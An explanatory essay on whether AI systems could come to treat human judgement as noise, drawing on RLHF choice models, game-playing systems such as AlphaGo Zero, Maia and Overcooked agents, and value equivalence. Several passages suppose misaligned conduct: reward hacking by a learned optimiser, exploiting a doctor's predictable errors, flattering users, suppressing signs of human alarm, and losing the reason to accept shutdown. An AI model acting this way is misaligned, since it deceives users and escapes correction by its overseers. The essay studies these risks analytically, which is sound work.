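# Could AI systems come to treat human thinking as noise or error?

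## What it means for a machine to treat human thinking as noise

AI systems learn from people, advise them and take orders from them, and in each role a person's judgement will sometimes differ from the system's. Depending on its design and training, the system may then discard the human judgement as random variation, treat it as a predictable mistake, or revise its own estimate.

### Noise, modelled error and evidence

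Suppose a program reads a chest X-ray and puts the probability of pneumonia at 80%, but a doctor looks at the same image and records "no pneumonia".

If past cases show that this doctor writes "no" about half the time, regardless of the image or the patient's actual condition, then the entry is *noise* and the estimate stays at 80%. Noise here means variation in a person's judgements or actions that a system leaves unexplained and gives no weight.

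Past cases may instead show that the doctor writes "no" 95% of the time when the shadow lies behind the heart, whether or not the patient is ill. The entry is then a *modelled error*, a departure the program can predict from the answer its own calculation favours. The estimate again stays at 80%, because the doctor is equally likely to write "no" either way. But the program can now correct the entry, copy it (if its job is to draft the report this doctor would sign) or exploit it, for instance by sending this doctor the images that somebody wants marked "no".

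Or the doctor may have examined the patient. Suppose she writes "no" for 90% of patients without pneumonia and for 30% of patients with it. Her entry is then *informative evidence*, a human judgement that changes the system's own estimate of what is true or wanted. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, the program's 4 to 1 odds of pneumonia are multiplied by 0.3/0.9, which gives odds of 4 to 3, or a probability of about 57%.

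Whether a system ignores people, whether it understands them and whether it defers to them are three separate questions. The arithmetic separates how well the program predicts the doctor's answer from how far that answer moves its estimate. For the shadow behind the heart, the program predicts her answer correctly 95% of the time, but her answer doesn't change its estimate. So a system could have a detailed model of human psychology and still give no weight to anyone's opinion. Conversely, a factory machine that halts whenever somebody presses a red button defers completely but has no model of people.

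"Error" also needs a standard, and the field has several. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) finds no unified definition of a rational agent. Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected value. Bounded optimality means doing as well as possible with limited computing resources. A doctor who has forty seconds per image and skips the least promising corner of the film errs by the standard of perfect rationality, but perhaps not by that of bounded optimality. A program that scores her against a perfect reader will therefore count some sensible uses of her time as errors.

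### Training and human models

Designers of most current systems choose an *objective*, the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as prediction accuracy, game wins or a rating. An automatic procedure then adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the score improves. The designers do not write a rule for handling disagreement, and training tends to keep whatever treatment of people improves the score.

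A trained system need not pursue anything itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of an image classifier. Training searches for parameters that classify images well, but the resulting network generally does not search for anything. A *learned optimiser* is a trained system that itself searches for actions or plans that score well by some internal criterion, which can differ from the training objective. An assistant rewarded in training for agreeing with its raters could in principle end up with an internal criterion in which the raters' opinions matter only as a means to a high score.

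Language models go through two stages of training. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict text. Given the start of a document, it assigns probabilities to what comes next. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent (a system that takes actions, such as running code, over many steps), often using human ratings or answers that a program can check. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common post-training method. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they prefer, and further training moves the language model towards outputs that people rate higher.

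These objectives handle human mistakes differently. Text prediction rewards a model for assigning high probability to the mistakes authors actually made. RLHF rewards it for whatever raters like, including what they like by mistake. Training on checked answers rewards only correct answers, so a human opinion helps only when it leads to one.

A *human model* is any part of a system that predicts what people do, believe or want. Designers write some human models by hand. *Human irrationality* (2021), a study of how machines can infer goals from flawed behaviour, builds several by altering one term at a time in the equations of a perfect planner. Changing how heavily the planner discounts the future produces a model of a short-sighted person, and changing the consequences it expects from its actions produces a model of an optimistic one. Other human models emerge from training. A base model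 may predict short-sighted remarks very well although nobody programmed short-sightedness into it, so researchers have to infer its assumptions from experiments. A typical assistant is made using both kinds, since the base model learns its human model from text, while the reward model usually relies on a hand-written formula for how people choose.

### Noisily rational choice

The usual formula is *noisily rational choice*, or Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with random slips:

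P(a) ∝ exp(U(a)/β)

Here P(a) is the probability that a person picks option a, U(a) is what the option is worth to that person, exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means that the values are scaled to sum to 1. The parameter β (beta) sets the size of the slips. As β approaches 0, the person always takes the best option, and as it grows, the options become closer to equally likely. Much of the literature, including *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), inverts the parameter, so that a large β means a careful chooser.

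If a person chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, the formula at β = 0.25 gives the options weights of exp(4), about 54.6, and exp(0), which is 1, so the person picks the better option 98% of the time. At β = 2 the weights are exp(0.5), about 1.65, and 1, so the person picks the better option 62% of the time.

A system that learns from choices uses the formula in reverse to infer what the options are worth, and β determines how strongly each choice counts as evidence. Suppose the system does not know which option is worth 1 and starts from even odds. The person picks the left one. If the system assumes β = 0.25, it becomes 98% confident that the left option is better. If it assumes β = 2, it becomes only 62% confident and would need eight such picks in a row to reach 98%. With β large enough, no realistic number of picks would noticeably change its estimate, and the system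 would in effect be treating the person's choices as noise. In RLHF, designers normally set β in advance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes standard approaches as treating it as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of human feedback.

β is hard to learn from a person's choices alone. Only the ratio U(a)/β enters the formula, so doubling both the person's values and the size of their slips leaves every probability unchanged. A careless person with strong preferences can therefore produce the same data as a careful person with weak ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning some options whose worth is already known.

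Part of the formula's appeal is that it assumes little. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it for a person who settles for good enough, when all the modeller knows is that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an amount ε on average. Many patterns of choice would fit that description. The Boltzmann formula gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly and so adds least to what the modeller knows. The randomness in the formula therefore reflects the modeller's ignorance about why people fall short, rather than a finding that they fall short at random.

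Other models of human choice make different assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points to random-utility models, in which people always choose the best option but the value of each option varies randomly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a variant in which labellers follow the formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) accounts for people who repeat the same mistake and lets the system adapt to each person. A *misspecified human model* is one whose assumptions do not match how people behave. Systematic human bias is the obvious way the formula above could be misspecified.

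### Agents and devices

Models of noisily rational choice assume that the person has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does not take this for granted, and sets out how an artificial observer could decide whether behaviour is better described as goal-seeking or as mechanical. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and predicting it by treating the thing as if it had beliefs and desires.

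In their scheme a *device* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, of the form "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* has a goal and a slip rate ε: it takes a best action for the goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action the rest of the time. The observer gives both descriptions a prior probability of one half and computes how probable the observed behaviour would be under each. Bayes' rule then gives

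P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the goals and slip rates under consideration, and M_d is its probability averaged over the devices.

For example, suppose a target appears at random on the left or the right, and a person picks the correct side in 9 of 10 trials. A goal-seeker who slips 10% of the time would produce this sequence with probability 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 0.039. Coin flips would produce it with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.00098. The goal-seeking description makes the sequence about 40 times more likely, so if the two descriptions started out equally probable, the goal-seeking one now has a probability of nearly 98%. The one miss does little to weaken that description because it allows for slips.

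The factor of 40 overstates the case for goal-seeking because it assumes that the observer knew the slip rate beforehand. Orseau and colleagues' basic formula treats all slip rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives the ten trials a probability of 1/110, only about nine times higher than the coin does. The lead shrinks further when the alternative is a reflex that responds to whichever side the target is on, with unknown reliability for each side. If the target appeared five times on each side, their device formula gives the sequence a probability of 1/180. Goal-seeking is then favored by only 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%, so ten trials of such a simple task barely distinguish a purpose from a reflex.

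Both descriptions make the person's choice a good guide to where the target is, so the difference between them hardly matters to anyone trying to find it. A thermometer is a mechanism, and its readings are excellent evidence. In the same way, describing people as mechanisms does not mean treating their judgement as noise.

Orseau and colleagues tested the scheme on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description fitted much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was favoured by about 940 to 1, and it was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. In another run the triangle headed for one balloon, then switched to another. The observer counted these moves as purposeful if its hypotheses included agents that change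 goals, because such an agent fitted the moves far better than any device did. Without those hypotheses, the device description fitted better and the same moves counted as mechanical.

Random movement fitted neither the device description nor the agent description. After 100 random steps, the probabilities were 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent, but only because the device description fitted slightly less badly. The experiments involved no human subjects and only four possible goals, so they illustrate a method but provide little evidence about how any deployed system models people.

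### The case for expecting people to lose weight

People answer slowly, contradict themselves from one day to the next and cost money to consult. A system that optimizes for high scores will use a source of information as long as the improvement in its score outweighs the time and money spent. As the system becomes more accurate, asking people improves its score less but takes just as much time and money.

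A system can have reason to ignore people completely even when they are good judges. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, a system is right 95% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds on the system's answer are (0.95 × 0.2) to (0.05 × 0.8), which is 4.75 to 1, or 83%. The person's objection is evidence, because it lowers the system's confidence from 95% to 83%, but it never changes the answer. A system that is rewarded only for final answers and penalized for each consultation would do best to stop asking. This requires no hostility or low opinion of the person, but it does require that the system's confidence be much the same from question to question. If its confidence on a particular question falls below 80%, it should adopt the person's answer when they disagree.

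The bluntest published version of this idea concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that humans "will just slow you down" in designing an experiment or building a power plant. It cites chess, where a human and a machine together now play worse than the machine alone, and medical diagnosis, where doctors who combine their knowledge with AI often do worse than the AI. It also argues that a superintelligence would not need humans for a diversity of views, because it could design AI minds more varied than people are. Another page on the site, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, applies the argument to the AI company xAI, which says it plans to make its AI care about truth and curiosity and expects that the AI will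 then value people. The page argues that living people would be far from the most efficient source of truths.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reach a milder conclusion and present it as a research programme. Human raters usually judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it caps an agent's performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. An agent that learns to imitate human thought may also inherit its fallacies. If it had been trained on the experts of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits. Silver and Sutton would rather base rewards on measured results, such as exam scores or the strength of a material. People would still give feedback on their own experience. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it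 was tasty, which Silver and Sutton consider better grounded than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

Other researchers list the same human weaknesses and draw the opposite lesson. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise, and conclude that the task is to amplify human signals so that they stay reliable. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models the person who gives feedback as a communication channel with two limited-capacity stages, forming a judgement and putting it into words. Information about what people value still has to pass through that channel. The disagreement seems to depend on whether there is a source of information other than human judgement. Chess has one, because its rules determine who won, but nothing comparable determines what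 a person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) derives a machine's reason to accept being switched off from the assumption that the human is somewhat rational. A machine that treated its user's commands as chance events would lose that reason.

The value of human disagreement to current systems can be measured. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three human raters with AI models on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement is true or an agent's plan is unsafe. Shi and colleagues too describe the human overseer as "fast becoming the weak link". Yet the unassisted committees scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%, and they often failed on different questions. The committee alone was right on 12.7% of questions and the model alone on 15.5%, so when only one was right, it was the committee 45% of the time. A perfect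 judge of which to believe would score 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for ignoring the humans.

No such judge was available. Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations for choosing between the human and the machine answer, mostly from signals of confidence. Even with the best choosing rule for each configuration, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. The human answers carried information that the tested methods could not pick out, and a training process with the same difficulty would give a model little reward for listening to people. The study also bears on the claim about more varied AI minds. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, so for now a person was a better source of a different opinion than a second model. However, neither model was designed to differ from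 the other, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models often fail.

### The opposing expectation

A different argument is that if language models are trained on what people wrote and how people rated it, a system that scores well on that data must model people closely.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that people write from their beliefs, desires and intentions, so the opening of a document constrains what its author probably thinks and wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example in which a base model is prompted with a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from David, who has been quietly pursuing the same job. The model continues the story with David giving a lukewarm reference, which requires it to keep track of what each character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training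 then refines one such character, the Assistant, using the same stock of human traits. If they are right, how an assistant treats human opinions would largely follow from the kind of character it plays. They say they are unsure how complete their account is.

A system can model human thinking closely without trusting it. In *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky stresses that developers train language models to predict human errors, and that predicting an error differs from being prone to it. An actress who knows someone well enough can act out that person's mistakes without sharing them. In the terms used above, text prediction would then produce modelled error on a vast scale, but leave open whether the model ever treats human judgement as evidence.

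A reply under the post disputes part of this, arguing that a model has limited capacity and would waste it by predicting a person's random errors. For systematic errors, the reply argues, the simplest method is often to emulate the process that produced them. A model that predicts a fallacy by running through the fallacious reasoning is more like the person than the actress is, and might fall for the fallacy itself. Whether a given model does this or predicts errors as the actress does is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by type of error.

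The forum post *AI Needs Us?* argues that an AI that wanted to maximise its knowledge would preserve humans, because no simulation of them can be perfect. Even if that were so, the AI would value people as a subject of study, and it might still give their opinions no weight.

### Kinds of evidence

We can measure how well the program that reads X-rays understands the doctor by comparing its forecasts of her entries with the entries she makes. But it could forecast every entry correctly and still give her judgment no weight.

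To test whether a program treats a doctor's judgement as noise, an experimenter can hold the medical image fixed, change the doctor's entry and see whether the program's estimate changes. If it does, the experimenter can then check whether it changes more when the doctor has a record of being right. A program that yields equally to every objection has learned to defer without learning which doctors are reliable.

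Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. A *probe* is a simple classifier that tests whether a piece of information, such as the doctor's likely answer, can be read from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activity and see the output change. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, where they may mention a person's mistake or dismiss an objection. This written reasoning is hard to rely on because it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

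Formal results are proofs about idealised agents. They can show that a machine with certain beliefs about people will defer to them, or stop deferring, under conditions that no experiment could reproduce exactly. How far these proofs apply to the X-ray program depends on how closely its model of people resembles the one in the proof.

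## Game-playing systems trained with and without human data

Games allow an unusually clean comparison between a program's judgement and a person's. The rules determine who won, people have recorded hundreds of millions of games, and researchers can train almost the same network either to win or to predict a person's moves.

### AlphaGo Zero

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Its developers first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through games against itself. Silver and colleagues (2016) write that the self-play adjusted the network towards "the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy".

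Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, present a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that never sees a human game. It begins with random parameters and the rules of Go, and its only opponent in training is itself. In each position a neural network outputs p, a probability for every move, and v, a forecast of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead through 1,600 simulated lines of play and produces π, a better set of move probabilities, from which the program picks its move. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then lowers the quantity

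l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalises the network for giving low probability to moves the search gave high probability, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. The formula contains no human moves, ratings or preferences.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but started from human games and relied on some hand-written features, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human data.

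Silver and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, training the same network design to predict moves in a database of amateur games. On a separate set of professional games, this human-trained network predicted 54.3% of moves. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of self-play training, and a larger version predicted 51.3% after 40 days. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained program within its first 24 hours of training.

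When a professional plays a move that the search rates as inferior, the human-trained network is rewarded for predicting that move, while the self-play network is rewarded for predicting the move the search would choose. For example, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard professional corner sequences but later favored variants that were previously unknown. It still matched about half of professional moves, presumably because strong players and strong programs often find the same move.

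The network trained without human data predicted the winners of professional games more accurately than the human-trained network, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. (Silver and colleagues write the opposite in their main text, but their table gives these figures.) The comparison is loose, because the human-trained network's training gave predictions of the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight. Still, a program can predict some results of human play without any data about people, since a strong position helps whoever holds it.

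AlphaGo Zero's input consists of the current position, the seven before it and the colour to play, so an opponent's blunder appears only as a new arrangement of stones. The system has no estimate of any player's reliability and no way to represent one, so it would be misleading to say that it treats human moves as noise.

### Maia and the regularity of human mistakes

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted the network design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, Go and shogi, to predict the next move a human chess player will make. Their system, Maia, consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow band of skill. The bands range from 1100 to 1900 on the rating scale of the website Lichess, where the average is about 1500.

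Maia also differs from AlphaZero in that it does not search ahead. Adding search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because searching reveals consequences that people overlook. Showing the network the previous 12 moves, six by each player, raised accuracy by about 3 points.

An alternative to training on human games is to weaken a strong chess engine until it loses as often as a person does. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited how far ahead Stockfish, the leading engine of the time, could search, and these versions matched 33% to 41% of human moves. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, did better when sampled at different stages of its training, but never exceeded 46%. Maia matched 52.9% at best and 46% at worst, when the network trained on 1900-rated players had to predict the moves of 1100-rated players.

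Each Maia network predicted human moves most accurately near the skill level it had trained on. Every Stockfish version, by contrast, predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the versions that searched deepest were the most accurate even for weak players. A weakened engine may lose as often as a beginner, but it makes different mistakes.

Human mistakes were fairly predictable. McIlroy-Young and colleagues define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Maia predicted such moves better than Leela did in almost every comparison. A separate network, trained to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board position and 71.7% when also given information such as the players' ratings and remaining time, compared with 50% for guessing. For positions that many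 players had faced, a network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of them would blunder.

The network still failed to predict about half of all moves. Some of these failures reflect positions with several good moves, where even a perfect account of human thinking might not determine which one a player picks. Before training, the researchers also removed moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock, to avoid situations in which players move at random. This in effect classed hurried moves as noise in advance, so the network could not learn any pattern they might follow.

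### What later versions added

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves on a test where Maia-2 matched 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. Part of the gain may come from giving Maia-3 the preceding positions, which Maia-2 does not receive. GPT-3.5, an older language model, matched 53.7% on the same test, an early example of a language model predicting human choices.

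Monroe and colleagues also put the Chessformer design into Leela, where it added more than 100 points of playing strength. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of the time. The design produces a stronger engine when trained on engine games and a better imitation of club players when trained on Lichess games. The training target, rather than the network's design, therefore determines whether the network represents people.

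Some of the variation that Maia leaves unexplained comes from differences between individual players. According to *Matilda* (2026), a study of playing style, earlier researchers improved Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points by training it further on one person's games, but needed at least 5,000 games per player. A later system, Maia4All, makes individual predictions from about 20 games. What counts as noise therefore depends on the model, because a player's habitual error can look like random variation among all players rated 1500 but be predictable with a model adapted to that player.

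When such a network predicts a weak player's moves, it could fail to represent the threats a beginner misses, or it could represent them and still predict the blunder. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested this on more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating setting but the best move at higher ones. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in the network's internal activity. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating setting.

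They then retrained only the final layer, which converts internal activity into moves and holds 8.2% of the parameters. At the lowest rating settings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions the layer had not trained on. A layer trained only on the network's activity at the highest rating kept most of the improvement at lower ratings, which suggests that the retrained layer had not simply learned some chess from the best moves used as its training answers. Amplifying internal features linked to the relevant concepts, without retraining, also raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

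Maia-2 thus resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who knows the right answer but acts out someone else's mistake. The resemblance may hold only for the positions that Jiao and colleagues selected, in which the network was known to find the best move at some setting. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a related effect in Maia-3, whose rating input is a point on a straight line between a "weak" and a "strong" vector. Moving along that line changes which layers the network relies on, even though its parameters stay fixed.

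The formula for noisily rational choice always gives the best option the highest probability, whatever the value of β. But in the same million positions, Maia-2 predicts that a weak player's most likely move is a blunder. To the extent that its predictions are right, no value of β can reproduce those players' choices if U(a) is a move's real chance of winning. The formula would need a U(a) that describes how the position looks to a beginner.

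Maia's training rewards it for predicting the move a person played, whether or not that move was right. This gives human judgement no authority over what the system takes to be a good move. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind the move.

### Partners in Overcooked

AlphaGo Zero's ignorance of people did not hurt its play, because Go is competitive. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate the reason with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the first, a program chooses a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if its human opponent errs. In the second, the players share the score, and the program chooses the branch that leads to 8 points if its human partner also plays perfectly, but only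 1 if the partner errs.

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. Each soup they serve earns the team 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchen layouts in which the cooks easily get in each other's way.

The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others with a varied population of AI partners. For a third kind of agent, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each layout, trained a simple network to imitate the players, and used this network as the agent's training partner. To score all the agents, they built a second imitation of human play from separate recordings.

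The agents trained without human data scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the simulated human, often no better than the plain imitation network. The simulated human's clumsiness explains only part of the loss, since an agent trained with that same simulated human scored much higher with it. The agent trained with the first human model came closer to that level, even though its model was so crude that it got stuck walking into walls or other players until a hand-written rule freed it.

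Sixty people then played with the agents. Those whose partner had trained with a human model scored higher than those with a self-play partner (p = 0.01) or a population-trained one (p < 0.01). The human-model agent was ahead in three of the five kitchen layouts and roughly level with the best alternative in the other two. In some layouts, people paired with it also scored significantly higher than pairs of people did. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because real people adapt.

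In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually moved as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and they kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and it stood waiting for a soup from that pot while the person filled the bottom one. People learned to work around these habits, so part of the team's score came from their understanding of how the agent behaved. The agent trained with a model of human play used both pots and sometimes led, sometimes followed.

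A self-play agent learns to work with a copy of itself, so its model of a human partner is badly misspecified. But having a human model isn't necessarily better than having none. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program that treated its model of the partner as exact. It did well when the model was correct, but when the model was slightly wrong, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse.

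The human data may have helped mainly by adding variety. An imitation of human play is erratic, so training with it might prepare an agent for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the population-trained agents had met varied partners and still failed, but they did not rule it out. Later work gives the idea some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained to handle many different conventions, meaning shared habits such as circulating clockwise. With 25 human players in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

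### Diplomacy and play anchored to human habits

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres and submit their moves at the same time. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, describe it as a mix of teamwork and betrayal. They studied the version without messages, in which players must infer each other's intentions from their moves. They trained a network on more than 150,000 human games, then improved it through self-play.

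A later program, DORA, used no human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that it became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player game poorly with anyone other than copies of itself. The difference has a theoretical explanation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can find a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. No such guarantee exists in general for seven players. Whether it is wise to leave a border undefended depends on how the neighbour interprets it, and different groups of players can settle on different interpretations. Carroll and colleagues mention that AI agents playing the cooperative card game Hanabi learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable,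 which no human partner would have understood.

Researchers therefore anchor the program's play to human play. They train an imitation network on human games, which gives each move a a probability τ(a). Then they have the program choose its own move probabilities π to maximise

(expected value of the move) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and λ sets the price of departing from human habits. For a single decision with known values Q(a), the best solution is

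π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

If τ gives every move the same probability, this becomes the formula for noisily rational choice, P(a) ∝ exp(U(a)/β), with Q(a) in place of U(a) and λ in place of β. A larger λ then means more random choice. If τ favors some moves, the formula describes players who start from habit and partly correct it by calculation. Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 1 more. The formula gives B a probability of 86% at λ = 0.25, but only 15% at λ = 2, which is close to the 10% in human play.

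Some stronger players predict people as well as weaker ones do, although AlphaGo Zero did not. The 2022 Diplomacy paper describes earlier work in which anchored play was much stronger than pure imitation and predicted human moves at least as well. Monroe and colleagues mention that a similarly adapted search slightly improved the prediction of human moves in chess, where an ordinary search had made Maia's predictions worse. A network that only imitates people seems to miss some of the calculation they do.

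Human games are useful in Diplomacy because they show what the other six players are likely to do. A customary opening may be weak under perfect play but still be the right choice when the other players expect it. Human habits therefore affect the program's estimate of a move's value in Diplomacy, but not in Go.

### What a planner's model can leave out

Grimm and colleagues (2020) offer a way to make this difference precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a planner that learns a model of its environment and uses it to evaluate its options. They argue that because the planner has limited capacity, its model should preserve what matters for those evaluations rather than reproduce the whole environment.

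The basic step of such planning is the Bellman update, which estimates the worth of a situation from what comes next:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ·v(s′)]

Here s is the current state, π is the policy (the rule for choosing actions), r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v assigns a value to each state, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future, and E is the average over what might happen. Two models are *value equivalent* for given sets of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them, even if the models differ in every other respect. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, notes that such models can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which plans with a model it has learned.

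Imagine a robot that delivers parcels through a door controlled by a porter. An open door leads to a state worth 10 and a closed one to a state worth 2, with no immediate reward and γ = 0.9. On good days the porter opens the door 80% of the time when the robot knocks, so the update is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) = 7.56. On bad days he opens it 30% of the time, and the update is 3.96. The difference of 3.6 is a product of three factors:

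0.9 × (0.8 − 0.3) × (10 − 2)

The middle factor would be zero if the porter's mood did not change the chance of an open door, and the last factor would be zero if the robot had an equally good route around the door. In either case, the model could leave out the porter's mood and still produce the same updates. Otherwise it has to keep some information about him, but only the probability that he opens the door. It can discard his reasons, his beliefs and whether he minds the knocking.

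The same test applies to what the porter tells the robot. Suppose he says the lift is broken. If his reports are usually right, a state in which he has said this is worth less than one in which he has not, so the model must keep the report as evidence. If he says it equally often whether or not the lift works, and the remark affects nothing else, the updates are the same with or without it, and the model can treat it as noise.

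The choice of policies can also leave people out of a model, because the planner may never consider the actions for which they would matter. A robot that considers only routes avoiding the door doesn't need to model the porter, although he could still lock it out of the building.

People can also drop out of a model because training never included them. Value equivalence compares a model with a particular environment, and a self-play agent's training environment contains no people. In Go this is harmless, since a strategy that works against the strongest opponents usually works against people too. In *Overcooked* it makes agents worse at playing with human partners. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents learned no explicit model, so value equivalence applies to them only by analogy, but they learned to estimate the value of actions in a kitchen where the partner was a copy of the agent.

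Value equivalence defines what a model can omit without making its planning worse, but a trained network may not omit all of it. A network with spare capacity could retain a lot of information about people that it never uses in planning.

### The role of people in the "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose extending trial-and-error learning from games to the wider world. They acknowledge that its earlier successes came in simulators with a single, precisely defined reward, and that the method did not carry over to open-ended problems. They argue that training on human data allowed AI systems to handle such problems, but that the systems lost the ability to discover their own knowledge.

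Silver and Sutton's proposal gives people a larger role than AlphaGo Zero did. They sketch a reward with two levels, because a single measured reward would not produce an assistant that users can steer. A user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns it into a mixture of measured signals, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to improve that mixture, and the user's reports of how satisfied they are adjust it. A small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of autonomous learning. Silver and Sutton also say in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

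Silver and Sutton see a possible safety benefit in agents that adapt to human reactions. An agent could notice that its behaviour is causing concern or distress and change course, and people could correct a badly chosen reward step by step. If an agent began turning everything into paperclips, signs of human alarm would alter its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

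Value equivalence suggests how the arrangement could go wrong. If the top-level objective is the user's reported satisfaction, a planner's model must keep whatever changes those reports, including the user's health and the user's susceptibility to flattery. The model would still represent people in some detail, and the planner could exploit their mistakes. The paperclip example also depends on expressions of alarm still changing the reward, and on the agent having no way to suppress the alarm instead.

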